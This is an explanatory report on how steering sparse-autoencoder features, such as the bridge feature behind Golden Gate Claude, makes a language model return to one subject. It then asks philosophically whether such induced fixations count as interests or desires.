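# Steering-induced topic obsession in language models and what it shows about apparent interests

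## Language models, internal features and steering

A language model is a computer program that writes text. Researchers can alter its internal activity so that it keeps returning to one subject whatever a user asks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, demonstrated this in May 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to most questions. If turning up one number can make a model talk like an enthusiast, this raises the question of what such talk shows about its interests.

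Models also return to certain subjects when nobody has altered them, which can look like a sign that the model is interested in something or wants something. This report uses the more neutral word *preoccupation* for output that keeps returning to one subject when nobody has asked for it. An *induced fixation* is a preoccupation that somebody has produced by changing the model's internal activity. How much we can learn about unaltered models from an induced fixation depends on exactly what the change does, which requires some technical background to explain.

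### Writing one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, a rare one several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) · …

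Here s₁ is the first token, s₂ the second, and the bar means "given". The program then uses a separate rule to pick the next token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling and is why the same question can get different answers. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, which includes everything the model has written so far. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

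The model's final step gives each token a score z and makes its probability proportional to e^z, so adding 4 to one token's score multiplies its odds by e⁴, or about 55. As an invented example, if the word "bridge" had a probability of 1 in 10,000 at every step of a 300-token reply, the chance of it appearing anywhere in the reply would be about 3%. Adding 4 to its score at every step would raise its probability at each step to only about 0.5%, but the chance of it appearing somewhere in the reply would rise to about 80%. Once the word appears, it becomes part of the input, and a text that has mentioned a bridge is more likely than most to mention it again.

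### Four ways to change what a model writes

The prompt is the text that a model receives before it starts to write, and changing it is the easiest way to change the output. Anyone who wants a poem about baseball can ask for one. To make the subject recur, Jørgensen and Hansen put an instruction before each request telling the model to always work baseball into its responses. Companies use the same method, called a system prompt, in which the operator places an instruction before the conversation that the user usually does not see. A user who did not know about the instruction might well take the baseball talk for enthusiasm. But the instruction is part of the model's input text, so the model can refer to it if somebody asks why baseball keeps coming up.

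Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, changes the model itself. It adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers, learned in training, that its behaviour depends on. Developers change the weights a little at a time so that the model gives the example texts a higher probability. After enough example conversations in which the assistant mentions baseball, the model will mention baseball with no instruction in the prompt.

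Reinforcement learning also adjusts the weights, but it works from scores, so nobody has to write examples of the behaviour it produces. The model writes several replies, a person or another program scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. If the high-scoring replies happen to share a quirk of subject or phrasing, training can strengthen that quirk along with the quality the scorers wanted.

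Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, but leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged. When researchers stop steering, the same model with the same prompt returns to its ordinary probabilities. When Anthropic released its bridge-obsessed model, it said it had not asked the model to play a part, added a system prompt or fine-tuned it. A steered model's input therefore doesn't mention the intervention.

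Steering is not an especially good way to get a subject into a text. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, has a second model rate steered texts from 0 to 2 on fluency, on whether they follow the user's instruction and on how naturally they include the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one of them makes it zero. On this test, simple baselines, including plain prompting, beat steering with the kind of feature that Anthropic used. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute how bad the result was. When they selected features using forum posts that users had already tagged by subject, steering came close to a light form of fine-tuning, though it still fell short of prompting. Steering is useful for the present question because the experimenter knows what caused the model to talk about the subject.

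### Features and the sparse autoencoder

Current language models are mostly transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. At each token position the model carries a long list of numbers, typically thousands of them, from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this list the residual stream. *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives the rule by which it changes from one layer to the next:

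hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the list at layer l, and Fₗ(hₗ) is what that layer computes from it and, through a mechanism called attention, from the lists at earlier positions. Each layer adds its result to the list, so the final list is the starting list plus every layer's contribution. The model computes its scores for the next token from that final list. Whatever a researcher adds at a middle layer therefore stays in the list unless a later layer subtracts it, and every later layer computes its contribution from the altered list.

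Steering adds a direction that corresponds to a concept. A list of numbers can stand for a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and moving the point in a given direction means raising or lowering the numbers in fixed proportions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper behind the bridge demonstration, starts from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in this sense. A *feature* is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept. A second hypothesis, superposition, is that a model fits in more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

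If that is right, looking at individual neurons (the single units inside a layer) will not reveal the features, and mostly it does not. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. The same researchers describe the hypotheses as a theory that is useful in practice but has not been tested much, so the hypotheses are less secure than their everyday use might suggest.

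To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's internal activity into a few active features at a time. It has two parts. The encoder takes the activity x at one token position and gives each feature i an activation:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ are numbers that the autoencoder learns. The maximum with zero means that an activation is never negative, so that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity as a weighted sum of feature directions:

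x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant list, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training balances two penalties. One is on the squared difference between x and x̂, which favours accuracy, and the other is on the total amount of activation, which favours using few features. Neither penalty depends on whether a feature matches a concept, so it is a fairly surprising finding that the surviving features so often correspond to something a person can name.

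Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity, so the features may miss up to 35% of it. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

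Features come without labels, so researchers name each one by reading the texts on which it activates most strongly. Such a label describes what the feature responds to, but the feature may not affect the output in the same way. For example, a feature could respond reliably to bridges and have no effect on what the model writes. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) refers to cases where such a label "names an activation regime rather than a causal axis". Researchers can test for a causal effect by changing the feature's activation and observing the output.

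One such experiment by Templeton and colleagues concerned a feature that activates on computer code that adds numbers. They gave Claude a short function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the result with inputs 1 and 2. Without steering, the model answered 2. When they set the addition feature to five times its highest recorded activation, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs, although the prompt did not mention addition. The intervention changed both the answer and the explanation, rather than just making a particular word more likely.

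Anthropic ran that experiment on its own closed model, so it matters that others can get the basic technique to work. Ronge, Maier and a colleague (2026) tried to replicate Anthropic's main results with openly available autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1. They reproduced basic feature extraction and steering, but had reservations.

### Clamping

*Clamping* is steering that holds one feature at a fixed value whatever the text is about. Templeton and colleagues do it by splitting the activity at the middle layer into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error, that is, whatever the reconstruction misses. They replace one feature's activation with a value of their choice, put the error back as it was, and let the later layers run on the result. Before the change, then, the activity is

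x = b + f(x)d + (the other features) + error

and after it

x′ = b + cd + (the other features) + error.

Subtract the first line from the second and nearly everything cancels, which leaves the formula for clamping:

x′ = x + (c − f(x))d

In this formula, x is the activity at one token position before the intervention, and x′ is the activity after it. The encoder computes the feature's activation, f(x), from x. The researcher chooses the value c, and d is the feature's direction. The intervention moves the activity along d if c is larger than f(x), and in the opposite direction if c is smaller. Setting c to zero removes the feature's contribution. The researcher can also choose a negative c, which the encoder never produces, to add a negative multiple of the direction.

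Researchers usually state c as a multiple of the highest activation recorded for the feature on the autoencoder's training texts. Templeton and colleagues typically try values between −10 and 10, and they report that interesting results usually require values outside the range the feature reaches on ordinary text. They guess that this is because related features normally become active together, while the experimenter raises only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the output typically degenerates, for instance into repeating a single token endlessly. They apply the change at every token position in both the user's question and the model's reply.

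The phrase "turning up one number" describes the intervention accurately but is a little misleading about its effects. Clamping fixes the weight of one direction in the decoder's sum. Running the encoder again on x′ would not necessarily return c, because the encoder's weights for a feature need not line up with the decoder's direction. The readings for other features could also shift, since their directions are not quite at right angles to d. Later layers then compute with the altered activity, as with the addition feature.

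A simpler kind of steering adds the same vector every time:

x′ = x + λv

Here v is a direction and λ a fixed strength. The direction can come from an autoencoder or another source, such as the difference between a model's average activity on two sets of texts. Concept injection uses the same kind of intervention, adding a known concept's activity pattern to test what a model reports about its own state. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) builds its vector from a feature's direction and maximum activation, and can compute it once in advance. Clamping requires running the encoder for each token, because f(x) changes from token to token.

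The strength λ is hard to interpret without knowing how large the model's ordinary activity is. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports average residual-stream vector lengths of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, and accordingly tests strengths of up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. These maximum strengths are large, ranging from under a third to nearly two thirds of the average length.

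The two methods give different results when the text is already about the subject. Suppose a bridge feature's highest recorded activation is 8 (again an invented figure) and a researcher wants ten times that, or 80. On a question about income tax, the feature's activation is 0, so clamping and a fixed vector of strength 80 both add 80 units of the bridge direction. On a question about the bridge, the activation might be 8. The fixed vector again adds 80, for a total of 88, so the two questions still differ slightly along that direction. Clamping adds only 72, so the bridge direction has a weight of exactly 80 for both questions.

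## How amplifying one feature made Claude return to the Golden Gate Bridge

The feature behind Golden Gate Claude came from the largest of Anthropic's three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 34 million features. Its identifier, 34M/31164353, gives the autoencoder's size and then the feature's number. The texts that activated it most were about the Golden Gate Bridge, including one in which a traveller has to hurry to see the bridge before sunset.

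### Checking what the feature responds to

Templeton and colleagues set out to show that the text concerns the bridge when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes what the model writes in the expected way. They call the first property specificity. To measure it, they drew roughly 1,000 activations of the feature from the autoencoder's training data and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger Claude model, to rate from 0 to 3 how well each piece of text fitted the proposed description. A 0 meant that the feature had nothing to do with the text, a 3 meant that it cleanly identified the words on which it was active, and 1 and 2 covered looser connections. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand.

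The ratings depended on how strongly the feature was active. At strong activations they were consistently high, and the strongest examples were essentially all references to the bridge. At weaker activations the texts also mentioned similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions.

A feature that only recognised the English name could have passed this test, but two other results suggest that the bridge feature responds to the bridge as a subject. The researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. On every sentence they tried, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned its features from text alone.

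The researchers had more difficulty measuring the converse, how reliably the feature activates when a text is about the bridge, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of such texts. They also chose this feature, and three others they examined with it, because the meanings were easy to state. The bridge feature is therefore a favourable case, and we can't infer much from it about the rest of the 34 million features.

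### Clamping to ten times the maximum

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to 10 times its highest recorded activation, the model started to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature had been inactive on the prompt before they intervened, so the subject did not come from the text. This is decent evidence for the feature's label, because the researchers had chosen it based on the text the feature responded to, and it also fitted the feature's effect on what the model wrote. Clamping a related feature, which responds to transport infrastructure, to five times its maximum had a milder effect. The model mentioned a bridge in an answer that would otherwise not have contained one.

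The clamped model called itself the Golden Gate Bridge, which is hard to explain as fondness, since people who love the bridge don't normally claim to be it. The clamp adds the concept of the bridge at every token, including those where the model is computing what to write about itself, but adds nothing about how the bridge and the model are related. The later layers have to produce some continuation from that mixture, and "I am the bridge" is one of the available ones. This is only a guess, since Templeton and colleagues do not trace the computation behind that answer.

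Anthropic announced the public version on May 23, 2024, two days after the paper, in a post that TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude* reproduces. For 24 hours, visitors to Claude's website could click a small bridge logo to talk to the steered model. According to Anthropic, most of its replies mentioned the bridge, even when the bridge was not directly relevant. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it would likely say it looked like the Golden Gate Bridge.

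In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison recorded two more answers. He asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model first suggested "Golden Gate", which it described as fitting for a bird with a striking orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". He also got a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that involved pouring the warm chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination" and letting it dry, after which the bridge would remain open to pedestrians.

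Some of these answers fulfill the task better than others. Paying a toll is a valid way to spend $10, and "Golden Gate" is a usable name for a pelican, but the recipe replaces the pretzels with the bridge. Anthropic or amused users picked out all of these examples, so we cannot tell from them how common each kind of answer was.

Anthropic's announcement also gives no figure for how strongly the public version amplified the feature. The factor of 10 comes from the paper's example, and the public version may have used a different one.

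### Why a constant push gives a recurring subject

The intervention was the same for every question, yet the answers differed and fitted the questions to some extent. The question about the $10 shows how this can happen. The clamp acts at every token of the question and the reply, so "spend" carries as much of the bridge direction as any other word. The later layers therefore receive the bridge direction at the current position and, through attention, from all the earlier ones, with no separate copy of the original activity for comparison.

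Those later layers can respond to a clamped feature much as they would if the input had activated it. Templeton and colleagues found another feature that activates on mistakes in computer code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero. They gave the model a correct function for adding two numbers and clamped this feature to three times its maximum. The model produced an error message, as if the function had failed. When they put a misspelling into the function and clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model gave the result that the correct code would have produced.

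With the bridge feature, the later layers end up giving higher scores to words connected with the bridge. As in the earlier example, a small rise at each token can change a whole answer. Suppose this time (the numbers are again invented) that a word has a probability p of 1 in 100,000 at each token, and that steering raises its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 6. That multiplies the odds by about 403 and raises the probability to about 0.4%. The probability that the word appears at least once in an answer of 200 tokens is

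1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

which goes from 0.2% without steering to about 55% with it.

The effect is larger for a subject than for a single word, because a subject is usually associated with several words. The Golden Gate Bridge can come up through fog, cables, tolls or San Francisco. If ten such words each started at a probability of 1 in 100,000, a push of only 4 on each would give about a two-thirds chance that at least one appeared in the 200 tokens.

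This calculation treats the tokens as independent, but each one depends on what the model has already written. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that once the word has appeared, its unsteered probability rises tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. Without steering, the chance of a second mention in the next 200 tokens is about 2%, so the text will probably move on. Steering still adds the push of 6 at every token after the mention, which raises the probability to about 3.9% per token, so the word comes back about once every 26 tokens.

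The first mention of the bridge cannot raise the bridge feature any further at the middle layer, because clamping holds it at a fixed value. The mention can still raise other features, which the researchers left free to vary. The features with the closest directions to the bridge feature include several for particular places in San Francisco, and these could become active normally once the text has mentioned the bridge. The model can also attend to the word itself, which is now in the context.

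Anthropic's researchers chose the subject when they chose which feature to clamp. The steps don't depend on the model already leaning towards the bridge, and they would be the same for the brain science feature.

### From no visible change to nonsense

The strength of the push greatly affects how obsessed the model appears. The table continues the invented example of a single word that starts at a probability of 1 in 100,000, but leaves out the feedback.

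| Added log-odds | Probability at each token | Chance of appearing in 200 tokens | Average appearances in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.007% | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 55% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 2.9% | 99.7% | 6 |
| 10 | 18% | nearly 100% | 36 |

A push of 2 makes the word seven times as likely, which no reader would notice. At 8, the word appears about six times in a typical answer, which looks like an obsession. At 10, it makes up almost one token in five, too many for a sensible English paragraph.

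The first systematic measurements of steering on Claude came five months after the bridge demonstration. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias or political ideology, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. The researchers used questions on general knowledge (MMLU) and biomedical research (PubMedQA) to check whether steering damaged the model. They tested for the intended effect with multiple-choice questions that reveal social biases and others that ask for a position on abortion or immigration. They sampled ten answers to each question.

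Accuracy held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5, a range the researchers call a "sweet spot", and dropped sharply outside it. At the extremes, steering sometimes made the model unusable. The bridge feature was not among the 29, and the evaluation describes adding a constant while the earlier paper describes clamping, so the two scales may not match exactly. If they roughly match, the model that called itself the bridge was steered well outside the range in which it could still answer exam questions normally.

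Durmus (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, shows a model's outputs for one prompt at three steering strengths, using a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias. The prompt asked the model to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". At strength 0, the model offered six completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it gave one completion with "she" and then explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote chattily about the shortage of men in elementary teaching. That output was still mostly readable English and close to the feature's subject.

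Steering also changed answers on subjects that the features did not seem to be about. Going from −5 to 5 on the gender-bias feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigrants taking jobs increased it by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that one can't always predict what a feature will do from the texts on which it activates. Prompting had similar side effects, as instructions about abortion also shifted the model's answers on immigration.

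The 2024 evaluation measured where performance fell off but did not explain why. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give a mathematical account for a simplified model, using a steering vector that is the difference between average activity on texts with the concept and on texts without it. For each token z they define a number M(z), which is the average log-probability of z after texts with the concept minus its average log-probability after texts without it. A word like "bridge" would have a high M for the concept of the bridge, and "the" would have an M near zero. It follows from their definitions that steering with strength α changes the token's probability p(z) to

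p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / (the sum of the same product over all tokens)

This has the same form as the invented example, with αM(z) as the push, except that every token now gets its own push and the probabilities of all tokens must sum to 1. That constraint is why very strong steering ends in repetition. Suppose that M is 2 for "bridge" and 1 for "cables". At a moderate strength, both words become more common. As α grows, the probability of "bridge" rises faster, and eventually the probability of "cables" falls as a result. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise to a peak and then decline in this way, while only those with the highest M keep rising. In the limit, the model produces almost nothing but those few tokens. This fits the endless repetition of a single token that clamping produced at about 100 times the maximum.

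As steering strength increases, the total probability of the concept's words follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first. Reading only the output can be misleading in this flat part, because the probabilities may already be changing while the words are still too rare to appear in a sample. A small increase in strength may therefore produce an obvious fixation in a model that showed no sign of one.

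In the simplified model, steering at any strength also worsens predictions of ordinary text. The researchers measure this by the increase in cross-entropy, which is roughly how poorly the model predicts that text. When the steering strength α is small, the increase is proportional to α², so halving α cuts it to about a quarter.

They also prove a result about very large pushes in real transformers. Before a transformer computes its scores, it rescales its list of numbers to a standard size. If the push is enormous, the rescaled list points almost exactly in the direction of the push, and the user's question no longer makes any difference. A request for a love story and a question about $10 would then get the same probabilities for the next token. The push in Golden Gate Claude was clearly well short of this, since the model suggested paying a toll to one user and wrote a romance for the other.

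The same researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, which included character traits such as joy and subjects such as mathematics. At each steering strength, they generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where punctuation marks became the most probable tokens at certain strengths and displaced the concept. In every model, cross-entropy rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at the extremes. The tests did not use clamped autoencoder features, which the researchers leave to future work, so they support the account of Golden Gate Claude only by analogy. The broad shape probably carries over to clamping, but the particular strengths may not.

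In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how steering changes text that is still readable. They steered three open models towards or away from behaviours such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. A judge model then compared the steered answers with unsteered ones on 15 aspects of the writing, including formality, repetition and self-reference. Of 495 tests, one for each combination of model, behaviour and aspect, 424 showed a statistically significant shift. Steered answers were generally more ambiguous, self-contradictory and metaphorical. Perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is, correlated poorly with these shifts, at no more than 0.38.

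This matters for anyone who reads a steered model's style as a sign of enthusiasm. The car in love with its bridge may come partly from a general drift towards metaphor and partly from the bridge feature. This is only a possibility, because Adarsh and colleagues steered behaviours rather than landmarks, and their judge agreed only moderately with a human on most of the 15 aspects.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why steered models lose track of the question. The researchers studied steering that acts on attention queries, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the attention. Steering shifted attention from those tokens to less informative ones, and stronger steering shifted more of it. When the researchers blocked nearly all changes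 in attention, the steering mostly stopped working. When they blocked only the shift away from the important tokens, they kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the damage to other abilities by a factor of five to seven. Clamping a feature at the middle layer changes much more than the queries, so this mechanism may explain only part of why Claude lost track of the question.

### What weak activations mean

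The discussion so far has relied on the label "Golden Gate Bridge", which comes from the feature's strongest activations. Readers of the paper objected that most of the feature's activations are weak, and that the texts that activate it often have little or nothing to do with the bridge, even by Claude 3 Opus's ratings. If so, the label describes the feature's strongest activations but not its usual behaviour.

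Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the feature is less specific when its activation is weaker, and suggest several possible reasons. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is relevant. The feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder might have failed to separate the bridge from neighbouring concepts, or other features might interfere because their directions are not quite at right angles to this one. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations.

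In "Scaling Monosemanticity", the researchers are not very worried that weak activations fit a feature's label less well. They expect very weak activations not to mean much, and they note that setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. They add that the largest activations, which fit the label, have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

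That is a reasonable defence of the steering experiment, which set the feature to ten times the highest value the researchers had recorded, but it does little to explain the feature's weak activations. Clamping a feature far above its normal range shows the effect of a large amount of that direction. A small amount might be a faint trace of the bridge, a sign of a broader subject such as tourist sights, or an autoencoder error. The clamped model's answers are compatible with all three.

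This feature can be active without the model thinking about the bridge. When the feature is near its maximum, the bridge is very probably in the text, and the model is representing it. But activation at a few per cent of the maximum while the model answers a question about income tax is poor evidence of a hidden preoccupation with bridges.

Even a strong activation is not a thought in the ordinary sense. Thinking about the bridge means thinking something about it, such as that it is beautiful or that the toll is too high. The feature would presumably be active in both cases, since its strongest examples have only the bridge in common. Clamping the feature makes the bridge the subject, while the rest of the model determines what the answer says about it.

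## Preoccupation, interest, desire and intention: what each requires

Clamping a feature makes a language model keep returning to a topic, but wanting something requires more than that. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar distinction between two kinds of research on the insides of AI systems. Some looks for concepts, such as "cat" or "bridge". Other research would look for what philosophers call propositional attitudes, such as believing that the bridge is red or wanting to win. Anthropic's bridge feature represents a concept. Turning it up might also give the model an attitude towards the bridge, depending on which attitude we mean.

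### When a recurring subject amounts to an interest

A preoccupation is a pattern in output, whatever its cause, so anyone can find one by reading enough replies and counting how often a topic comes up. A parrot that repeats one phrase all day has a preoccupation, and so did Golden Gate Claude. A tour guide who talks about the bridge all day doesn't have one, because her visitors have asked her to talk about it.

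When we say that a speaker has an interest, a desire or an intention, we are making a claim about what produces the pattern in what they say. Each of these is harder to establish than the one before, but the later ones don't imply the earlier ones. People intend to file tax returns that don't interest them, and someone can want a new bicycle for months without talking about it much.

An *interest* is a lasting, selective readiness to engage with a subject and find out more about it, which shows in choices as well as in mentions. Psychologists use the word both for being absorbed in something at the moment and for a fairly stable tendency to return to it. *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006) describes how the first can lead to the second. A television programme about bridges might catch a child's attention (triggered situational interest), and a school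 project might hold it (maintained situational interest). If she then starts borrowing books about bridges on her own, she has an emerging individual interest, which could become a well-developed one that lasts for decades.

The sequence is plausible, but *Interest development* (2017) described the empirical support for it as limited. That paper tested one link in the sequence on 187 primary school science students and reported that repeatedly arousing a situational interest affects how an individual interest grows.

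Golden Gate Claude reaches only the early part of this sequence. It was available for 24 hours, and nothing suggests that its fixation deepened in that time. The fixation was limited to one subject but appeared regardless of context, even in response to a request for a pretzel recipe. In the toll, love story and recipe examples, the model told the user about the bridge but never asked about it.

The missing questions are weak evidence because the examples were hand-picked. The way clamping works is stronger evidence. Readiness to learn about a subject should depend on what one has already learned. Curiosity about the bridge's height, for example, normally ends once someone gives the figure, but the clamped feature stays at the same value.

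An interest should also make a person better at the subject over time, since *Interest Development And Learning* (2019) reports that even a little interest helps attention and memory. Clamping adds no knowledge of the bridge, and strong steering made answers less accurate in Anthropic's 2024 tests. The induced fixation is therefore clearly a preoccupation, but at best a very poor example of an interest.

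### What would it be a desire for?

A visitor might conclude that Golden Gate Claude wants the bridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), most theories treat every desire as a desire for some state of affairs. For example, a woman who wants tea usually wants to drink a cup soon, and owning a cup she never drinks would not satisfy her.

The steered model might want the conversation to be about the bridge, the user to visit the bridge, the bridge to stay standing, or even to be the bridge. These desires would lead to different behaviour. A model that wanted people to visit would have a reason to give them bus routes, but no reason to include the bridge in a recipe. The clamp adds only the concept of the bridge, so it does not favour any of the four desires.

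The least demanding reading of the supposed desire is that it is for the conversation to be about the bridge. This reading also fits the most answers. The table adopts it and applies the main theories of desire that the encyclopedia describes.

| Account of desire | A creature desires something if it … | Does Golden Gate Claude qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple action-based | is disposed to act so as to bring it about | Yes, if writing counts as acting |
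| Belief-guided action-based | is disposed to do whatever it believes likely to bring it about | Doubtful |
| Good-based | believes that it is good, or it appears good to the creature | Only weak evidence |
| Attention-based | keeps thinking of it in a favourable light, which draws attention to reasons for it | Partly |
| Pleasure-based | is disposed to enjoy its seeming to be so and to dislike its seeming not to be | No good evidence |
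| Learning-based | uses representations of it to drive reward-based learning | No |

### The man who turns on radios

The simple action-based account requires very little for the steered model to have a desire, and a common complaint is that the account requires too little in general. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she doesn't want to. Even *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, which supports such theories, treats the simple formula as only a starting point.

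In a famous 1993 objection to the idea that a desire is just a disposition to act, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on every radio near him. He would not do this to hear music or the news, and he would see nothing good in a radio being on. It seems odd to say that such a man wants the radios on. Philosophers who think desire involves seeing something as good take the case to show that a disposition without this is not a desire.

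The radio man is probably the closest human case to Golden Gate Claude. In both, a state reliably produces one kind of behaviour, which seems to serve no further purpose. But the radio man can tell us that he sees nothing good in what he does, whereas the steered model praised the bridge's cables and wrote about a car that loved the bridge. This difference might matter to a good-based account.

The steered model's praise is weaker evidence than it seems that the model sees the Golden Gate Bridge as good. People who write about the bridge mostly admire it, so a model that has learned from their writing will tend to produce admiring words once the bridge is the subject. In the love story, the car loves the bridge, which doesn't show that the model does. But even if the model does not see the bridge as good, that might not rule out a desire. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, though it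 is doubtful that they represent anything as good.

A defender of action-based theories can instead reply to Quinn that the man, as described, only reacts to radios near him. He doesn't buy radios or pay his neighbours to switch theirs on, so he does not do whatever he believes would get more radios playing. If he also borrowed batteries and broke into a locked car to turn on its radio, it would be much more natural to say that he wants the radios on, even if everyone, including him, thought this was pointless. I think this is the better diagnosis, and it moves the argument from whether he sees any good in the radios being on to whether he is resourceful in getting them on.

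To apply the same test to the bridge, suppose a user promises to discuss it for an hour if the model first answers one tax question without mentioning it. If the model wanted to talk about the bridge and believed the user, it would have a reason not to mention the bridge yet. But the clamp would stay on throughout the tax answer, so the model would probably mention it anyway. This is a guess about one imagined case, and only experiments on goal pursuit can settle how steered models behave. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a test of ordinary models, which changed the quality of their work when told to try harder or to play a role, but not when better work would bring about outcomes they had said they preferred.

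### A mistake rather than a wish

Belief-guided accounts also have a problem, which the philosopher Dennis Stampe illustrated with a tennis player. The player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. His belief helps to cause the double fault, although he does not want to double-fault.

Something similar could happen in a language model, even though it has no nerves. Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. The two are easy to confuse in a system that writes by predicting text, because if the model represents a text as being about the bridge, the text is likely to end up about the bridge. An observer sees the model keep returning to the subject, as if it were pursuing it.

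The clamped model may therefore be more like somebody who thinks the conversation is already about the bridge than like somebody who wants to talk about it. This would fit Anthropic's experiment with the code-error feature, where the model reported a failure in a function that worked, and the model's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, which makes more sense as a mistake than as a wish. The comparison with a mistaken belief is loose, since nobody has shown that the clamped model would reason from the bridge's presence as a believer would, but it fits these examples at least as well as a desire does.

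### Intrusive thoughts, cravings and pleasure

A recurring thought is not necessarily a desire. A devoted father with obsessive-compulsive disorder might keep picturing himself dropping his baby down the stairs. The thought comes back more insistently than most desires do, but it horrifies him, and he may start avoiding the stairs.

T. M. Scanlon's attention-based account can handle this case. For Scanlon, someone has a desire when the thought of a thing keeps occurring to him in a favourable light and directs his attention to considerations in its favour. The father's thought recurs in a terrible light, so it does not qualify. Golden Gate Claude comes closer, because the bridge kept coming up and the model often described it warmly. Its suggestion to spend $10 on the toll might even count as a reason to cross. But the pretzel recipe contains no reason to do anything involving the bridge,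 and Scanlon's account depends mostly on such reasons. Scanlon also presents his condition as sufficient for a desire, but not necessary, so a partial match leaves open whether the model had one.

The father disowns his thought, but a person can disown something and still want it. Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and hates his addiction. He has a first-order desire to take the drug and a second-order desire, which is a desire about his own desires, not to act on the craving. He differs from the father in how he behaves. The addict looks for another dealer when his own disappears, while the father keeps away from the stairs. A steered model's apology for bringing up the bridge again would fit either case, and we would have to look at its other behaviour to tell which.

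Addiction is also a problem for the idea that desire is a disposition to pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something from liking it, and an addict may still crave a drug that he no longer enjoys much. Liking can also occur without wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Berridge and a colleague on rats that could still enjoy tastes after losing the brain's dopamine-based reward system. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers likewise distinguishes desires that involve feeling from goal states, and he thinks many philosophers confuse the two.

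Warm words about a bridge are therefore poor evidence of desire, even if we accept them as evidence of pleasure. We also have little reason to accept them as evidence of pleasure, because the model could have learned them from the large amount of warm writing about the bridge.

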